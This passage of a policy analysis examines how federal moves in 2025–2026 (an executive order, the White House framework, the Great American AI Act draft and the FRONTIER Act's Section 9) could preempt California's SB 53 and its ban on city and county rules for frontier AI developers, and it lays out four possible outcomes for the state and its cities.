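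Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" can also lose part of their money from BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. The order binds federal agencies but not California's Attorney General, who can keep enforcing SB 53 unless a judge stops him. The possible loss of BEAD money still puts pressure on the state.

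To get a state law struck down, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The known suits, by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, are over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and medical care. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a version based on giving people notice. No court had ruled by then, so the suits set no precedent. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may not have been Colorado's only reason for adopting a weaker law.

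None of the reported suits targets SB 53. One could have gone unreported, though a federal suit against California's best-known AI law would probably have been big news. SB 53 is also a less obvious target than Colorado's act, because it mostly requires companies to publish and follow policies they write themselves. It is probably most vulnerable to a claim that forced disclosure violates freedom of speech.

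In March 2026 the White House published a framework, which has no legal force, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". AP reported that under the framework states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which would cover SB 53. States would keep their general laws and control over their own purchasing, and local authorities would still choose where data centers go. Newsom's spokesperson called the framework another attempt to gut California laws that keep residents safe.

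On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement's theory, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, but courts don't have to agree. The theory also fits SB 53 poorly because that law doesn't regulate how an AI system makes decisions about people.

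Federal pressure can work without legal force. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, had the same computing threshold and 15-day incident-reporting deadline as SB 53, and nearly the same revenue threshold. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such a letter has less influence in Sacramento, where Democrats run the Legislature and Newsom has campaigned against Trump's AI plans.

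### The Great American AI Act

Both of the main House proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published the first, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption clause, Section 121, applies to state or local laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, so it would cover city and county rules.

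In return, the draft would make large frontier developers publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. These duties and the freeze would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call found no difference under the draft between federalizing those laws and overriding them.

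Critics mostly accepted the draft's duties but objected to its freeze on state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative because its effect on state law was so sweeping. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers asked Congress to remove the freeze. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In their letter, they predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court against other state laws.

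### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors answered with a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the same wider framework. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put heavier duties on developers than SB 53 does:

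- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, which SB 53 leaves to each company.
- Large developers would need a yearly outside audit, and the very largest would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.
- Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

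Under Section 9(b) of the federal bill, "no State or political subdivision of a State" may adopt or enforce a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Political subdivisions include cities and counties, so the bill explicitly covers them. Apart from this limit, someone who wants strict rules might well prefer the federal bill to SB 53 as it stands.

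The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, which would spare SB 53's existing duties and block only additions, or it could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors intended something close to the second meaning, since Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. But the summary isn't part of the statute, and California's lawyers would surely argue for the first meaning.

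The federal bill's sponsors read it as preempting SB 53's requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report incidents. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three preempted areas. The clause would also block most of what the Governor's experts want from the Legislature in 2027, including mandatory audits and a 48-hour reporting deadline. It might not block a state power to shut down a dangerous model. The bill makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit doesn't mention states. Developers would argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal system, and a court could agree.

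A ceiling also prevents the state from filling gaps that open later. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise but not lower the thresholds that decide which developers have federal duties. Section 9(b) protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, so a company that fell below the raised thresholds could escape state rules on the same subjects as well.

#### The savings clauses

Section 9(c) leaves states and their subdivisions free to act in four ways:

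- to apply general laws that don't target AI developers;
- to regulate the people and businesses that deploy or use AI, as long as developers get no duties about building or releasing models;
- to protect children from harms that arise from the use of AI;
- to govern how "State governments" buy and use AI.

The first exception should protect Bonta's suit against OpenAI, which relies on general nuisance and unfair competition law, and any similar suit by a city attorney. But Section 9(b) also covers an "order", so if Bonta won and the judge told OpenAI to hire outside auditors, the company could argue that the bill forbids that kind of requirement.

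The FRONTIER Act's last exception, for purchasing, refers to state governments and doesn't mention local ones. That is a problem for a city that buys AI only from vendors with audited safety practices, a policy that SB 53's ban probably doesn't affect. The city could argue that it belongs to the state's government for this purpose, or that a contract condition imposes no obligation on a company that is free to refuse it. Both arguments are reasonable, but the city would have to win one of them.

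SB 53's ban covers only frontier developers, so a city may be free to require smaller AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Section 9(b) of the bill would end that, because the incident reporting it preempts includes safety incidents involving any "AI model".

#### A year without rules

Section 9 has no delayed starting date, but large developers would get a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own duty to publish a framework, and the federal duty would not yet apply. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. A sentence delaying Section 9 until the federal duties begin would achieve this.

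### After the November elections

By September, the bill had seen no action beyond its referral to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it will die when the current Congress ends in early January. The next Congress will be very different, with at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

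On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She hasn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, but it is much harder to compare a law that requires more frequent audits with one that requires more thorough ones.

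The new majorities in Congress make a federal ceiling unlikely, at least in 2027 and 2028, but they can't enact a floor by themselves. Their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on an ordinary bill. Trump, who proposed a ceiling in his framework, could also veto a floor, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 conference in Washington where Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), discussed federal preemption. Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect the president to sign one within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

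### Four possible outcomes

The first two outcomes in this table are the most likely for 2027. The ceiling is based on the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and the floor is based on Trahan's outline.

| Outcome | What California could do | What a California city could do |
|---|---|---|
| No federal statute | Keep SB 53 and add to it | Nothing on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk; it keeps purchasing, zoning and suits under general state law |
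| Executive pressure only | The same, at the risk of federal lawsuits and lost broadband money | The same; it could not step in if the state weakened its law |
| Federal ceiling | Help enforce federal duties; add none on disclosure, audits or incident reporting | Less than now, because federal law would bar it too, and its purchasing rules would be less secure |
| Federal floor | Keep or adopt anything more protective than the federal rule | No more than now, because SB 53's ban would still override its rule |

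The ban could matter even if Congress never acts. Colorado weakened its own AI law while the federal government was suing. If California did the same, San Francisco couldn't keep the old requirements in force within the city. California seems unlikely to weaken its law under Becerra, who has promised to strengthen it.

A federal law that allowed stricter local rules would still leave California cities without power to make them, because it would remove only the federal obstacle and SB 53's ban would remain. In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a federal pesticide law did not preempt a town's stricter rules. It added that each state decides how to divide the remaining authority between itself and its local governments.

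A city might answer that the ban is a less protective state law, so the federal floor overrides it. *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) is a serious obstacle to that argument. Congress had overridden state laws that stopped "any entity" from offering telephone service, and Missouri cities argued that this included a state law barring them from offering it. The Supreme Court ruled against them because courts won't read a federal statute as interfering between a state and its own cities unless Congress makes that unmistakably clear.

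Trahan's bill would have to explicitly lift California's ban on city and county rules, and nothing in the reporting on her outline suggests that she plans to do this. It would be simpler for the Legislature to repeal Section 5(f). Repeal would give cities real power under a federal floor or with no federal statute, but little under a federal ceiling that names political subdivisions.

### Would the ban survive without SB 53's duties?

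Under Section 5(e), SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, but the ban on local rules is a separate provision, Section 5(f). If federal law displaced the duties on developers, California might be left with a ban on local rules and no working state rule for developers to follow. No court has considered the question, so this reading is an inference from the text.

The ban on local rules would probably survive federal preemption. Because of the phrase "to the extent," the Act would lose only the parts that federal law overrides. Neither House proposal would stop a state from restricting its own cities, so neither conflicts with Section 5(f). The severability clause, Section 5(a), also suggests that the ban would survive, since it keeps the rest of the Act in force if a court strikes down one part.

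A city could reply that section 5(f) begins "This act preempts", and that an act whose main provisions no longer apply has nothing left to protect from local interference. Its better argument is that California courts, when deciding whether part of a law can stand alone, consider, among other things, whether the Legislature would have adopted only that part. The ban was a concession in a bill that imposed new duties on developers, and it's hard to imagine legislators passing it by itself. The state could respond that the Legislature blocked local soft drink taxes without putting anything in their place. The text favors the state, and a judge would probably follow it, but this question is closer than whether the ban is valid in the first place.

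Whether SB 53's ban on local rules survives would make no difference on the subjects that a ceiling covers, because the FRONTIER Act would stop cities from regulating them anyway. It would matter in three other situations.

SB 53's ban would still affect cities on subjects that the federal ceiling leaves open. Suppose San Francisco required frontier developers to follow specific rules for securing model weights. Section 9(b) might not preempt this requirement, because it doesn't concern disclosure, audits, or incident reports. SB 53's ban would still override it, even though SB 53 only requires companies to describe their security and there may be no federal standard either. The Legislature could set a standard, but cities couldn't.

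SB 53's reporting duties could also be struck down in court, without any federal statute. If a judge held that they violate freedom of speech, the developers who brought the case would have no reason to challenge the ban on local rules, so it would remain. This is the worst outcome, because no government would have a working rule until the Legislature wrote a new one. A city couldn't prepare by passing an ordinance that would take effect only if SB 53 failed, since the ban covers local rules from the moment a city adopts them.

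The third is a pause like those Congress considered in 2025, which would suspend state rules without adding federal ones. If Congress froze state laws without mentioning cities, SB 53's ban would still block local rules on catastrophic risk. But most drafters do mention cities, as they did in the House proposals, and courts normally treat a local ordinance as state law when deciding whether federal law overrides it.

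When a federal freeze expired, SB 53's duties would take effect again without a new vote, because federal preemption doesn't repeal a state statute. Under the June draft, that would happen after three years. The ban on city and county rules would have stayed in place throughout the freeze.

Legislators could prevent this by making Section 5(f) apply only while the state's own duties on frontier developers are in force. Developers would still never face a city's rules on top of the state's, which is probably what the ban is meant to ensure.

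### Did the ban weaken the case for overriding state law?

Supporters of the ban could argue that it gives Congress less reason to override California. The industry's main argument for a national law is that companies can't follow a patchwork of different rules, and the ban means California adds one set of rules to that patchwork instead of dozens.

The argument is sensible, but events haven't supported it. In March 2026, with the ban already in force, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, justified the framework as a response to "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes", AP reported. In May, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom told the panel where Chilson spoke that waiting makes state laws harder to override because they differ. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft came soon after Illinois lawmakers passed their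 own frontier bill. All of this concerns differences between states, and nobody in this coverage complains about city rules or praises California for preventing them. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists SB 53 first among its targets.

The industry's figures are also about state legislation. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue if companies adopted AI faster. That estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even on those assumptions, California's ban on local AI ordinances of this kind would save almost nothing, because no city there had passed one.

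The ban seems to have had little influence on the debate over federal preemption. The argument that preemption is needed to avoid a patchwork of rules failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1 when SB 53 had no ban, and the White House kept making that argument after the ban took effect. The argument might still have been stronger without the ban. If San Francisco and Los Angeles had adopted conflicting audit rules in 2026, lobbyists would have cited both in Washington.

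The similarity among state laws probably weakens the argument for federal preemption more than the lack of city rules does. New York's law and Utah's bill both resemble SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk follows California's almost point for point, with cyber weapons added. A company that already complies with SB 53 would recognize most of the federal terms.

A better argument for national rules than the concern about a patchwork of state laws comes from Fiefia, a defender of state power, who told the December panel that states should keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. California could justify its ban on local rules the same way. If Congress accepted the argument and set a ceiling on state rules, California would lose its power over frontier developers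 for much the same reason its cities lost theirs.
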